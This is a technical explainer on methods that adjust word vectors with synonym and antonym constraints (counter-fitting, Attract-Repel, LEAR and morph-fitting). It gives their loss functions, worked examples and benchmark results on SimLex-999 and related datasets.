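Counter-fitting, which Mrkšić and colleagues published in 2016, pushes antonyms apart until they reach a set distance, which retrofitting does not do. Like retrofitting, it needs only trained vectors and a list of word pairs, but the list includes antonyms as well as synonyms. It measures distance by the angle between two vectors, so their lengths don't matter.

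### The three terms

The cosine distance $d(v_i,v_j)=1-\cos(v_i,v_j)$ is 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for vectors in opposite directions. Original vectors are $v$ and new ones are $v'$. The function $\tau(x)=\max(0,x)$ turns negative numbers into zero, so a pair that already meets its target adds nothing to the loss.

The antonym term runs over the set $A$ of antonym pairs:

$$AR=\sum_{(u,w)\in A}\tau\big(\delta-d(v'_u,v'_w)\big),\qquad \delta=1.0$$

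An antonym pair costs something as long as its distance is below 1. The synonym term runs over the set $S$ of synonym pairs:

$$SA=\sum_{(u,w)\in S}\tau\big(d(v'_u,v'_w)-\gamma\big),\qquad \gamma=0$$

Since $\gamma$ is 0, synonyms cost something until they point in exactly the same direction. The third term protects what the vectors learned from text:

$$VSP=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\tau\big(d(v'_i,v'_j)-d(v_i,v_j)\big)$$

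Here $N(i)$ is the set of words whose original vectors lay within a cosine distance of 0.2 of word $i$'s original vector. Computing all the distances would be slow, because the 76,427-word vocabulary has about 2.9 billion pairs. The full objective is the weighted sum $k_1AR+k_2SA+k_3VSP$, and the published experiments set the three weights equal.

Here are some invented distances for price words:

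| Pair | Relation | Old distance | New distance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheap, expensive | antonyms | | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| cheap, inexpensive | synonyms | | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| expensive, costly | old neighbours | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| expensive, pricey | old neighbours | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |

The antonyms have a cosine of 0.7 and the synonyms a cosine of 0.6. The preservation term adds a penalty because "costly" has moved away from "expensive", but none for "pricey", which has moved closer. It therefore helps keep a word's original neighbours nearby without preventing other words from becoming neighbours.

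The margin of 1.0 leaves antonyms at right angles, not in opposite directions, so "cheap" and "expensive" end up as far apart as two unrelated words. This suits SimLex-999, where raters scored opposites about as low as unrelated pairs. It also works for sets of more than two alternatives, such as "Chinese", "Indian" and "Italian", which a restaurant system may need to keep apart. Three vectors cannot all point in opposite directions from one another, but in a space of 300 dimensions up to 300 vectors can be mutually at right angles. The drawback is that, after counter-fitting, a cosine near 0 can mean either that two words are opposites or that they are unrelated.

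### What a step of gradient descent does

The retrofitting objective is bowl-shaped and has a simple update for each word. The counter-fitting objective has neither property, so counter-fitting uses stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the vectors a short way in the direction that lowers the objective. Mrkšić and colleagues ran it for 20 passes.

The direction of each move comes from the derivative of the cosine. For two vectors $u$ and $w$ at an angle $\theta$,

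$$\frac{\partial\cos(u,w)}{\partial u}=\frac{1}{|u|}\left(\frac{w}{|w|}-\cos(u,w)\,\frac{u}{|u|}\right)$$

This derivative is perpendicular to $u$ and has length $\sin\theta/|u|$, so a step rotates $u$ toward $w$ for synonyms and away from $w$ for antonyms. The next table shows an antonym pair that starts at cosine 0.7 and a synonym pair that starts at 0.6, with vectors of length 1, an illustrative step size of 0.1, and no other words nearby.

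| Step | Cosine of the antonyms | Cosine of the synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 5 | −0.09 | 0.94 |

The fifth step moves the antonyms slightly past a right angle, where the push stops. The pull on synonyms weakens as the angle between them closes, but it never stops. Retrofitting raised the cosine between two synonyms from 0 to 0.8 but no further, because it kept each word tied to its original position. Counter-fitting has no such tie, so synonyms without old neighbours to hold them back would keep converging toward a single direction for as long as the program ran.

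The factor $\sin\theta$ also makes the push weakest for the antonyms that lie closest together. In the invented counts earlier, "cheap" and "expensive" had a cosine of 0.983. The push at that cosine is about a quarter as strong as at 0.7, so the pair needs more steps to separate.

### How old neighbours follow

Unlike retrofitting, counter-fitting can move a word that the lexicon does not list, because the preservation term links the word to its original neighbours, some of which may be in the lexicon.

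Suppose three vectors lie in a plane, with "cheap" at 0 degrees, "pricey" at 40 and "expensive" at 46, and the only constraint is that "cheap" and "expensive" are antonyms. The preservation term applies to "expensive" and "pricey", whose original distance of 0.005 is within the radius of 0.2. It does not apply to the pairs that include "cheap", which are more than 0.2 apart. The antonym term turns "expensive" away from "cheap", and the preservation term pulls "pricey" along as the gap between "expensive" and "pricey" widens. The loss reaches zero only when "expensive" is at least 90 degrees from "cheap" and "pricey" is again within 6 degrees of "expensive". "Pricey" is then at least 84 degrees from "cheap", and the cosine between those two has fallen from 0.77 to 0.10 or less, although "pricey" is not in any constraint.

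The same links can also limit how far apart antonyms move. A distance of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If "cheap" and "expensive" both start within 0.2 of a third word, say "priced", they can be at most 74 degrees apart while both stay within that radius. Moving them to a right angle therefore incurs some preservation penalty. How far apart they end up depends on how many original neighbours they share.

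The choice of radius matters in principle because words with no original neighbours inside it are unrestrained. Mrkšić and colleagues found little difference in quality between radii of 0.2 and 0.4. The following year, however, Mrkšić and colleagues called the radius an "opaque hyperparameter" and did without it in their next method, Attract-Repel.

### Antonyms inside each other's neighbourhood

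Antonyms can be neighbours in the original vector space. "West" is the nearest neighbour of "east" in GloVe, so the pair may well fall within the 0.2 radius. If it does, the antonym term pushes the two words apart while the preservation term penalises any increase in their distance.

With equal weights, the antonym term in the formula as printed would not push apart the antonyms that start out closest, because the preservation term cancels or outweighs it. For an antonym pair at an original distance of 0.1, the antonym term starts at 0.9 and the preservation term at 0. If the words move apart to a distance of 0.5, the antonym term falls to 0.5, but the preservation term rises to 0.8, because the double sum counts the 0.4 increase once from each word. The total rises from 0.9 to 1.3, so for this pair alone the total is lowest when the words stay where they are. If the list gives each antonym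 pair in both orders, the antonym term also counts twice, and the total stays at 1.8 wherever the pair lies between its original distance and a right angle, which leaves no net push.

The published paper has no rule for antonym pairs that are also neighbours in the original space. Mrkšić's notes on the released program describe six settings, evidently the two margins, the radius and the three weights, but don't mention this case either. The results suggest that the program does not follow the printed formula exactly for these pairs. "West" disappears from the neighbours of "east" after counter-fitting. Also, if the preservation term kept antonyms together, a radius of 0.4 would do so for every antonym pair with a cosine above 0.6. Scores should then be noticeably lower than with a radius of 0.2, but they were not. This evidence is indirect, since other words can also move a pair apart. A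 new implementation based on the formula should remove the listed antonym pairs from the neighbourhoods before starting.

### The constraints

Mrkšić and colleagues used the 76,427 most frequent words in OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles, as their vocabulary. They took synonyms only from the largest edition of PPDB 2.0, and antonyms from both PPDB 2.0 and WordNet. The lists contained 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs.

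Those antonym pairs contain at most 25,604 different words, a third of the vocabulary, and the real number is lower because words such as "good" tend to have several antonyms. Most words can therefore be separated from their opposites only indirectly.

WordNet records antonymy between word senses, but each spelling has only one vector. The researchers therefore treated two words as antonyms if any of their senses were opposed. As a result, counter-fitting pushes two words apart as strongly when only their rare senses are opposed as when their main senses are.

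A designer can also add constraints for a particular application. For dialogue systems, the released program can read a list of the possible values for each setting, such as the types of food a restaurant serves, and treat all the values of one setting as antonyms of one another.

### Scores on SimLex-999

Mrkšić and colleagues adjusted two sets of 300-dimensional vectors, GloVe and Paragram-SL999. GloVe was trained on web pages. Wieting and colleagues trained Paragram-SL999 on PPDB paraphrases in 2015 and tuned it on SimLex-999 itself, so its score there was inflated even before counter-fitting. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings.

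| Vectors | Unadjusted | Retrofitted | Counter-fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Paragram-SL999 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Counter-fitting did better than retrofitting on both sets, and its 0.74 was the highest score reported on the benchmark at the time. It raised GloVe's score by 0.17, but the result was no better than the 0.58 that Faruqui and Dyer had already reached with vectors made from lexicons alone.

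A score of 0.74 is also above 0.67, the average agreement between two human raters, which most researchers had treated as the ceiling. A model can exceed 0.67 because it is compared with the average of many raters, which is less noisy than any one rater's scores. A fairer comparison is 0.78, the agreement between a single rater and that average, and all the vectors in the table score below it.

The comparison with retrofitting mixes two differences, since the two methods used different formulas and different word lists. Retrofitting ran on the PPDB lists that Faruqui and colleagues supply, which have no antonyms. To see where the gain came from, Mrkšić and colleagues ran counter-fitting again with only some of the constraints:

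| Constraints | GloVe | Paragram-SL999 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| PPDB antonyms | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| PPDB synonyms | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| WordNet antonyms | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| PPDB antonyms and synonyms | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| WordNet and PPDB antonyms | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| WordNet antonyms, PPDB synonyms | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| all three | 0.58 | 0.74 |

WordNet antonyms account for most of the improvement. Alone they raise the GloVe score by 0.11, about twice as much as the PPDB synonyms do, even though there are far fewer antonym pairs. For Paragram, they account for all of the improvement. Paragram was already trained on PPDB, so PPDB's synonyms added no new information and slightly lowered its score, as retrofitting did.

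The PPDB antonyms add little once the WordNet antonyms are included. The difference may be due to quality, since people compiled WordNet's pairs by hand. But the published figures do not include the number of antonym pairs from each resource, and a shorter list would also produce a smaller gain.

GloVe scores 0.46 after counter-fitting with synonyms only and 0.53 after retrofitting, which uses only synonyms. So counter-fitting was not better at using synonyms, at least with these lists. Retrofitting probably benefited from having more links (the main PPDB graph of Faruqui and colleagues has 374,555). Counter-fitting's advantage over retrofitting in the first table comes from the antonyms.

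Separating antonyms raises scores on SimLex-999, which measures similarity, but would lower them on WordSim-353, which also rewards relatedness. Mrkšić and colleagues say they use "improve" only with respect to a purpose and do not expect vectors adjusted for similarity to do better on relatedness.

### What replaces the opposites among the neighbours

The researchers also compared the nearest neighbours of three words in GloVe before and after counter-fitting:

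| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

Counter-fitting improves the lists for "east" and "expensive" as intended. It removes the other compass directions from the first list and "cheaper" and "inexpensive" from the second. However, the new list for "expensive" includes "afford", which is related to price but does not mean "expensive".

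Mrkšić and colleagues consider the new neighbours much closer to true similarity, which is doubtful for "British". The old neighbours "American" and "Australian" are also adjectives of nationality, while the new neighbours "London" and "BBC" are only associated with Britain. By the usual definition of similarity, the old list was arguably better. It was worse only for a program that must not confuse one nationality with another, as in a search for British food.

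"British" and "American" are co-hyponyms (members of the same category), not synonyms or ordinary antonyms. Counter-fitting has no constraint for co-hyponyms, so it can push them apart as antonyms, pull them together as synonyms, or leave them out. It treats word pairs that PPDB labels "Exclusion" as antonyms. That label may well cover nationalities, since being one thing excludes being another, which would explain why "American" and "Australian" are no longer among the nearest neighbours of "British".

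*A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which describes how a corpus of Turkish word relations was built, notes that counter-fitting depends on lexical resources that somebody has to compile first. Instead of moving vectors, it trains a classifier to sort word pairs into synonyms, antonyms and co-hyponyms, and uses the classifier to remove antonyms from lists of candidate synonyms. A classifier of this kind still needs labelled pairs to learn from, but it can then label pairs that no dictionary lists.

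### Corrections to pairs outside the lists

To see which errors counter-fitting fixes, Mrkšić and colleagues looked at the worst errors of the Paragram vectors on SimLex-999. They ranked all 999 pairs by cosine and by human rating. They called a pair a false synonym if it was in the top 200 by cosine but at least 500 positions lower by human rating, and a false antonym if it was in the bottom 200 by cosine but at least 500 positions higher by human rating. The term "false antonym" is loose, since the pair only has to look too dissimilar. There were 17 such errors, and they counted one as fixed if its two ranks differed by 100 or less after counter-fitting.

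| | Fixed, pair in the constraints | Fixed, pair not in the constraints | Not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False synonyms | sunset–sunrise, south–north, go–come | happiness–luck | forget–ignore, girl–maid, groom–bride, dinner–breakfast |
| False antonyms | none | polite–proper, violent–angry, cat–lion, laden–heavy | dumb–dense, adult–guardian, strength–might, water–ice, engage–marry |

Counter-fitting fixed eight of the 17 errors. Five of those eight word pairs appear in no constraint. The other three were in the antonym list, so the method had in effect been given the answers.

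The five indirect corrections must come from constraints on other pairs. For example, if the lexicon listed both "violent" and "angry" as synonyms of "furious", the synonym term would pull both toward "furious" and so closer together. The preservation term can have the same effect by pulling a word along with a neighbour from the original space. A pair's rank can also rise without either word moving if other pairs drop below it, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since each corrected pair had to climb or fall at least 400 places.

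Five pairs are a small sample, and a pair missing from the constraints may still consist of words that appear there in other pairs. "Polite" and "proper" are common words and probably have listed synonyms or antonyms. So these corrections show that the effect spreads from listed pairs to other pairs, but not that it reaches words missing from the lexicon. The analysis also examines only the old errors, so it does not count pairs that were right before and wrong afterwards. The rise in the overall score from 0.69 to 0.74 shows only that the improvements outweighed any new errors.

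Several of the remaining errors involve words with more than one sense. "Dense" means "dumb" only in one informal use. "Might" is far more often a verb than a noun meaning "strength", so its vector mostly reflects the verb, and a few constraints on the noun would have to move it a long way to bring it near "strength".

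## Attract-Repel: moving a pair relative to its rivals

Counter-fitting gives all synonym pairs one target distance and all antonym pairs another, regardless of where other words lie. But a cosine of 0.5 between "cheap" and "inexpensive" is high if every other word has a cosine below 0.1 with "cheap", and low if twenty unrelated words have a cosine of 0.7 with it. Attract-Repel, which Mrkšić and colleagues published in 2017, compares each listed pair with other words in the same training batch. It moves the pair only if the synonyms are not close enough, or the antonyms not far enough apart, relative to those words.

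### Paragram: synonyms against their closest rivals

The comparison comes from Paragram, the vectors that counter-fitting later raised from 0.69 to 0.74 on SimLex-999. Wieting, Bansal and colleagues (2015), in *From Paraphrase Database to Compositional Paraphrase Model and Back*, built the original version by adjusting finished skip-gram vectors on word pairs from PPDB. The program goes through the pairs in batches. For a pair $(x_1,x_2)$, it searches the rest of the batch for $t_1$, the word most similar to $x_1$, and $t_2$, the word most similar to $x_2$. It then takes a step to reduce

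$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{(x_1,x_2)\in X}\Big[\tau(\delta-x_1\cdot x_2+x_1\cdot t_1)+\tau(\delta-x_1\cdot x_2+x_2\cdot t_2)\Big]+\lambda\lVert W_{init}-W\rVert^2$$

$X$ is the set of pairs, $W$ is the table of all word vectors and $W_{init}$ is that table before training. As in counter-fitting, $\tau$ turns negative numbers into zero. The margin $\delta$ is 1, so a pair adds nothing to the loss only if its dot product is at least 1 higher than the dot product of either word with its rival.

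Without rivals, a model could minimise the distance between the two members of every pair by shrinking all vectors to zero. Wieting and colleagues tried minimising only the squared distance within pairs in the phrase version of their model, and the results were much worse. Using the most similar word as the rival also makes training more informative, because a randomly drawn word is often so far away that the pair's loss is already zero.

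However, the most similar word in the batch may be a true synonym, which the program then pushes away. Wieting and colleagues therefore trained a second version that excluded a word's PPDB partners and their dictionary forms from its possible rivals. This raised the SimLex-999 score from 0.56 to 0.58. Both versions had only 25 numbers per word and used 112,894 pairs. The skip-gram vectors they started from scored 0.21, and skip-gram vectors with 1,000 numbers per word scored 0.38.

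The better-known Paragram vectors have 300 dimensions. They start from GloVe, use cosines in place of dot products and were trained on 169,591 pairs. They scored 0.685 on SimLex-999 when the researchers chose the settings that did best on SimLex-999 itself. The score was 0.640 when they chose the settings using WordSim-353 instead, rewarding a high correlation on its similarity pairs and a low one on its relatedness pairs. Tuning on the test set therefore added about 0.045, and the 0.69 in the counter-fitting comparison includes that gain.

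PPDB pairs are all meant to be paraphrases, so Paragram's objective has no term for antonyms. It separates opposites only when one happens to be chosen as the other's rival.

### The three terms

Attract-Repel keeps Paragram's comparison and adds a mirror image of it for antonyms. Each batch contains some synonym pairs $B_S$ and some antonym pairs $B_A$. For a synonym pair $(x_l,x_r)$, the rivals $t_l$ and $t_r$ are the words in the batch closest to $x_l$ and to $x_r$, leaving out the pair itself. The attract term is

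$$\sum_{(x_l,x_r)\in B_S}\Big[\tau(\delta_{syn}+x_l\cdot t_l-x_l\cdot x_r)+\tau(\delta_{syn}+x_r\cdot t_r-x_l\cdot x_r)\Big],\qquad \delta_{syn}=0.6$$

For an antonym pair, the rivals are the words in the batch furthest from $x_l$ and from $x_r$, and the signs are reversed:

$$\sum_{(x_l,x_r)\in B_A}\Big[\tau(\delta_{ant}+x_l\cdot x_r-x_l\cdot t_l)+\tau(\delta_{ant}+x_l\cdot x_r-x_r\cdot t_r)\Big],\qquad \delta_{ant}=0.0$$

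The third term pulls every word in the batch toward its original vector $\hat x$:

$$\lambda\sum_{x\in B_S\cup B_A}\lVert\hat x-x\rVert_2,\qquad \lambda=10^{-9}$$

If the vectors have length 1, their dot products are cosines. The table below shows one of the two costs for some invented pairs.

| Pair | Cosine of the pair | Rival's cosine | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| synonyms | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.5 | 0.5 |
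| synonyms | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0 |
| antonyms | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.0 + 0.7 + 0.1 | 0.8 |
| antonyms | −0.15 | −0.1 | 0.0 − 0.15 + 0.1 = −0.05 | 0 |

The two synonym pairs are equally similar, but only the one with a close rival adds to the loss. The other pair causes no update through this term, though either of its words may still move if it is a rival to another pair.

When a pair has a nonzero loss, the step moves three words. Suppose a synonym pair is 60 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.5, and the left word's rival is 66 degrees from the left word on the other side, a cosine of 0.4. The step moves the left word toward its synonym and away from the rival, the synonym toward the left word, and the rival away from the left word. With an illustrative step size of 0.1, and after rescaling the vectors to length 1, the pair's cosine rises to 0.70 and the rival's falls to 0.14. The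 loss drops from 0.5 to 0.04, and more than half of the improvement comes from the rival's lower cosine.

For antonyms, the step also moves the rival, but in the opposite direction. If "violin" is the word furthest from "cheap" in the batch, the step pushes "expensive" away from "cheap" and pulls "violin" toward "cheap". "Violin" and "cheap" are unrelated, so this is an odd side effect, but it matters little if the rival is a different word each time.

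### Where the pushing and pulling stop

The margins are harder to satisfy than they look because the rivals are the most extreme words in the batch. In 300 dimensions, the cosines between random directions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.06. A batch of 50 synonym pairs gives each word 98 possible rivals, and the closest of 98 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.14. Synonyms would then need a cosine of at least 0.74 for their loss to be zero. Real word vectors are more crowded than random directions, which raises this requirement, and a larger batch raises it further by adding candidates.

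By the same reasoning, the furthest of 98 random directions has a cosine of about −0.14. Antonyms therefore have to move slightly past 90 degrees, where counter-fitting stops pushing them apart. They still end up only about as far apart as the least similar words in the batch, so again opposites and unrelated words can't be told apart by a low cosine.

The attract term can separate antonyms without any antonym pairs. Vectors learned from text place "cheap" and "expensive" close together, so if a batch contains both (cheap, inexpensive) and (expensive, costly), "expensive" is a likely rival of "cheap" and the step pushes it away. The step can also push away a true synonym from another pair, because Attract-Repel's rule as printed excludes only the pair itself, whereas Paragram's second version excludes a word's other synonyms too. By a rough estimate, with a million synonym pairs and batches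 of 50, a word shares a batch with another of its synonyms about once in a hundred batches.

A later variant replaces the single rival with all the words in the batch. *Semantic Specialization for Knowledge-based Word Sense Disambiguation* (2023) applies it to vectors for individual word senses, with the loss

$$-\ln\frac{e^{64\cos(s,s_p)}}{\sum_{s'}e^{64\cos(s,s')}}$$

where $s_p$ is a related sense and the sum runs over $s_p$, the other senses in the batch and up to five senses known to differ from $s$. Because of the factor 64, a rival whose cosine is 0.1 higher counts about 600 times as much. In practice the closest rivals therefore still decide most of the loss.

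### Two differences from counter-fitting

Mrkšić and colleagues name two differences between Attract-Repel and their earlier method, counter-fitting. One is that Attract-Repel's targets are relative and adapt to the space, while counter-fitting's are fixed. Suppose unrelated words in some set of vectors have an average cosine of 0.3, as can happen when the vectors share a common direction. Counter-fitting would still push the cosine of "cheap" and "expensive" down to 0, leaving them much further apart than unrelated words are. Attract-Repel would stop when they were as far apart as the least similar words in the batch.

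The methods also differ in how they preserve information from the text. Counter-fitting keeps a word near its old neighbours, while Attract-Repel only keeps each word near its own original position. Attract-Repel therefore doesn't need a radius or a list of neighbours, but it doesn't move words outside the lists. In the counter-fitting example, Attract-Repel would leave "pricey" where it was when "expensive" moved away from "cheap", unless "pricey" was in a constraint itself.

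The computation needed for counter-fitting's neighbourhoods becomes a serious problem with large vocabularies. In *Morph-fitting*, Vulić, Mrkšić and colleagues (2017) worked with 1,368,891 English words, which make about 940 billion pairs, and called counter-fitting computationally intractable at that size. The amount of computation in Attract-Repel depends on the number of constraints, not the size of the vocabulary.

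### A very weak pull toward the text

Mrkšić and colleagues used grid search to choose a weight of $10^{-9}$ for the pull toward the original vectors. The gradient of this pull has length $10^{-9}$, while the gradient of an active attract or repel term has length around 1. With plain gradient descent and a step size of 0.05, the pull alone would need 200 million updates to move a word by 0.01. Their optimiser, AdaGrad, weakens the pull on displaced words even more, because it takes smaller steps for coordinates that have already changed a lot.

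The term weighted by $\lambda$ has practically no effect. Retrofitting keeps at least half the weight on a word's original vector, however long it runs. Attract-Repel keeps information from the text because the vectors start there, because a pair stops moving once it is close enough or far enough apart relative to its rivals, and because training stops after a few passes through the constraints. The number of passes therefore matters more than $\lambda$, and three published uses of the method chose 5, 10 and 15.

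A grid search picked $\lambda=10^{-9}$, so larger values evidently did not improve the score that guided the search. The original vectors may still matter because they also set the starting positions, and a run from random starting vectors would test this better. But $\lambda=10^{-9}$ is unlikely to preserve the old relations between vectors for uses that need them, such as a search engine that relies on relatedness.

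### Results in four languages

Mrkšić and colleagues tested Attract-Repel on SimLex-999 in English, German, Italian and Russian. The first three rows of the table use no constraints or only constraints within each language. The last row adds constraints between languages.

| Vectors | English | German | Italian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Counter-fitting | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
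| Attract-Repel | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Attract-Repel, with cross-lingual constraints | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

With the same kinds of constraint, Attract-Repel scored higher than counter-fitting in all four languages, by 0.07 in Russian and by 0.15 to 0.21 in the others. Counter-fitting, which had succeeded in English, slightly lowered the scores for German and Italian. This is a better comparison than the 2016 paper's test of counter-fitting against retrofitting, because those two methods also used different word lists.

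The 2017 table gives the English GloVe vectors a score of 0.32, while Mrkšić and colleagues had reported 0.41 in 2016, mainly because the human ratings are different. Leviant and Reichart (2015), in *Separated by an Un-common Language*, translated SimLex-999 into German, Italian and Russian and had native speakers rate the pairs. To treat the four languages alike, they also collected new English ratings, with 13 raters for each group of 50 pairs, and the 2017 table uses these.

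The translations needed new ratings because the language of the question affects the answers. Groups of English raters agreed with each other at 0.84 on average, but with German raters at only 0.65. Part of this gap comes from translation, since the two German translators chose different words for a fifth of the list, and an English word with several senses often has no single equivalent.

There is no fixed conversion between scores on the original and new English ratings. The best Attract-Repel vectors score 0.751 on the original ratings and 0.71 on the new ones, a difference of 0.04, while the difference for unadjusted GloVe is 0.09. Counter-fitted Paragram vectors score 0.74 on the original ratings, so Attract-Repel leads them by only about 0.01. Scores also depend on how the vectors are prepared. Wieting and colleagues measured 0.38 for GloVe on the original ratings after keeping one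 vector per word regardless of capitalization.

### Which constraints, and which margins

The same program can do much better with other word lists. Vulić and Korhonen (2018), in *Injecting Lexical Contrast into Word Vectors by Guiding Vector Space Specialisation*, ran Attract-Repel on Google's skip-gram vectors with 1,023,082 synonym pairs and 380,873 antonym pairs from WordNet and Roget's thesaurus. They also tried adding to the synonym list 326,187 pairs of a word and its immediate generalisation, such as "employee" and "worker". The scores are correlations with the original SimLex-999 ratings and with the SimVerb-3500 ratings.

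| Constraints | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.414 | 0.348 |
| antonyms | 0.596 | 0.589 |
| synonyms | 0.748 | 0.728 |
| synonyms and antonyms | 0.778 | 0.767 |
| synonyms, generalisations and antonyms | 0.791 | 0.770 |
| synonyms and an expanded antonym list | 0.736 | 0.708 |

In Attract-Repel, synonyms alone account for most of the gain, whereas in counter-fitting most of it came from WordNet's antonyms. This could be because Attract-Repel uses a far larger synonym list, or because its attract term can push opposites apart when they are rivals.

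Vulić and Korhonen expanded the antonym list to over 10 million pairs by combining it with the synonym list. If "a" is a synonym of "b", and "b" is an antonym of "c", then "a" and "c" become antonyms. Using the expanded list lowered the scores. Some of the new pairs, such as "smooth" and "shake", are hardly opposites, because the chain passes through words with more than one sense.

Vulić and Korhonen set both margins to 1.0 instead of 0.6 and 0.0, so in practice training keeps pushing antonyms apart until it ends. With a margin of 1.0, an antonym pair has zero loss only if its cosine is at least 1 below that of the furthest word in the batch. Since a cosine can't go below −1, every other word in the batch would need a cosine of at least 0.

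They also tested the vectors on 950 questions from the Graduate Record Examination, which ask for the best antonym of a word among five options. The program picked the option with the lowest cosine similarity to the word. The original vectors scored 0.48 and the best adjusted vectors 0.92, while looking up the answer in the antonym list scored 0.62. With synonym constraints alone the score dropped to 0.33, presumably because pulling synonyms together and pushing rivals away makes unrelated options more distant, so the program picks them over the true antonym.

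### Constraints between languages

The cross-lingual constraints come from BabelNet. They can pair "expensive" with the Italian "costoso" as synonyms, or "cheap" with "costoso" as antonyms. The program marks each word with its language and puts the words of all the languages in one vocabulary. The method needs no other change.

The cosine between an English and an Italian vector is initially meaningless, because the two sets of vectors come from separate training runs and the 17th number in an English vector has no connection with the 17th number in an Italian one. The constraints have to bring the two sets into a common arrangement, which means moving many words a long way. The weak pull toward the original vectors helps here, because a strong one would keep each language in its own arrangement.

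In the resulting space, words from all four languages are comparable, and scores within each language are also higher. Compared with using constraints from one language only, scores rise by 0.19 for German, 0.11 for Italian, 0.06 for English and 0.05 for Russian. Even English, which has the best lexical resources, improves from 0.65 to 0.71. One likely reason is that other languages supply indirect links. If English "inexpensive" and "affordable" are both linked to the Italian "economico", the attract term pulls them together even if no English list pairs them. These links can also introduce errors, since "economico" can mean "economic" too.

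Mrkšić and colleagues also created versions of SimLex-999 for Hebrew and Croatian, which have fewer lexical resources. Linking each language to English raised the Hebrew score from 0.28 to 0.51 and the Croatian score from 0.21 to 0.62, larger gains than counter-fitting achieved for English with English constraints. Mrkšić has since released such bilingual vectors for English paired with 51 other languages. The approach still needs a lexicon that covers the language, a requirement that later methods try to remove by transferring the adjustment to languages without constraints.

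### LEAR: vector length for general and specific words

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't express that a dog is an animal but an animal is not necessarily a dog. Linguists call this relation hypernymy, and "animal" is the hypernym of "dog". Vulić and Mrkšić (2017), in *Specialising Word Vectors for Lexical Entailment*, use the length of the vectors for it, since cosine similarity ignores length. Their method, LEAR, adds a list of directed pairs such as (dog, animal) to Attract-Repel. It treats each of these as a synonym pair in the attract term, and for a specific word $x$ and a general word $y$ it also adds the cost

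$$D(x,y)=\frac{|x|-|y|}{|x|+|y|}$$

The loss falls as the general word's vector becomes longer relative to the specific one's. It stays between −1 and 1, so lengthening a vector further eventually has little effect. The program judges whether $x$ is a kind of $y$ by adding the cosine distance and $D(x,y)$, and a low total means that it is.

After training on 1,545,630 directed pairs from WordNet, the vector lengths were 0.87 for "terrier", 2.64 for "dog", 8.57 for "mammal", 11.91 for "animal" and 20.08 for "organism". For "dog" and "animal", $D$ is (2.64 − 11.91)/(2.64 + 11.91) = −0.64, and in the reverse order it is 0.64. If their cosine distance were 0.2, adding it to $D$ would give −0.44 for "a dog is an animal" and 0.84 for "an animal is a dog".

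The score also needs cosine distance, because length alone would classify "laptop" as a kind of dog. "Laptop" has a length of 0.60, which gives $D=-0.63$. Its cosine distance from "dog" should be near 1, which raises the total to about 0.37 and rules it out.

Vulić and Mrkšić tested this on HyperLex, a set of 2,616 word pairs that people rated by how far the first word names a type of the second. "Girl" and "person" received 5.91 out of 6, and "person" and "guest" received 1.73. LEAR's correlation with these ratings was 0.686, against 0.540 for the best earlier method. Removing the length term lowered it to 0.469, and removing the attract term for directed pairs lowered it to 0.529. On the simpler task of deciding which word in a pair is more general, LEAR was right 96% of the time, compared with 82% for looking the pair up in WordNet.

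On word similarity, LEAR and plain Attract-Repel with the same synonyms and antonyms both scored about 0.71 on SimLex-999 and 0.70 on SimVerb-3500. LEAR's vector lengths do affect programs that average word vectors, because "organism" would count 23 times as much as "terrier". Scaling all vectors to the same length before averaging avoids this. Like Attract-Repel, LEAR changes only the vectors of words in its constraints. *Specializing Distributional Vectors of All Words for Lexical Entailment*, by Kamath, Pfeiffer and colleagues, later extended the change to the whole vocabulary.

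### Morph-fitting: constraints from word forms

Morph-fitting runs Attract-Repel without a lexicon. It derives its constraints from word structure, using a few handwritten rules for each language. The rare forms of a word benefit most because text contains little information about them. In the German Wikipedia, for example, "katalanischem", a form of the adjective "Catalan", occurs only 9 times, while "katalanisch" occurs 2,097 times.

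Vulić and colleagues used only two rules to find English synonyms. The first pairs two words in the vocabulary if one is the other plus "-ing", "-ed" or "-s", such as "look" and "looking". The second does the same for words that end in "e", such as "create" and "creating". To find antonyms, they add a prefix such as "un-", "in-" or "dis-", or replace "-ful" with "-less", as in "careful" and "careless". They then combine the two lists, so that an inflected form of a word also becomes an antonym of the word's opposite. The rules produced 231,448 synonym pairs and 45,964 antonym pairs for English, and 648,344 and 54,644 for German, which has more endings.

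The table shows scores on SimLex-999, with the newer ratings for English.

| Starting vectors | Unadjusted | Synonym rules only | Synonym and antonym rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, GloVe | 0.324 | 0.376 | 0.438 |
| English, skip-gram | 0.339 | 0.385 | 0.439 |
| German, skip-gram with grammatical contexts | 0.267 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| German, trained with English | 0.354 | 0.414 | 0.421 |
| Italian, skip-gram with grammatical contexts | 0.237 | 0.351 | 0.391 |
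| Italian, CBOW | 0.363 | 0.417 | 0.446 |

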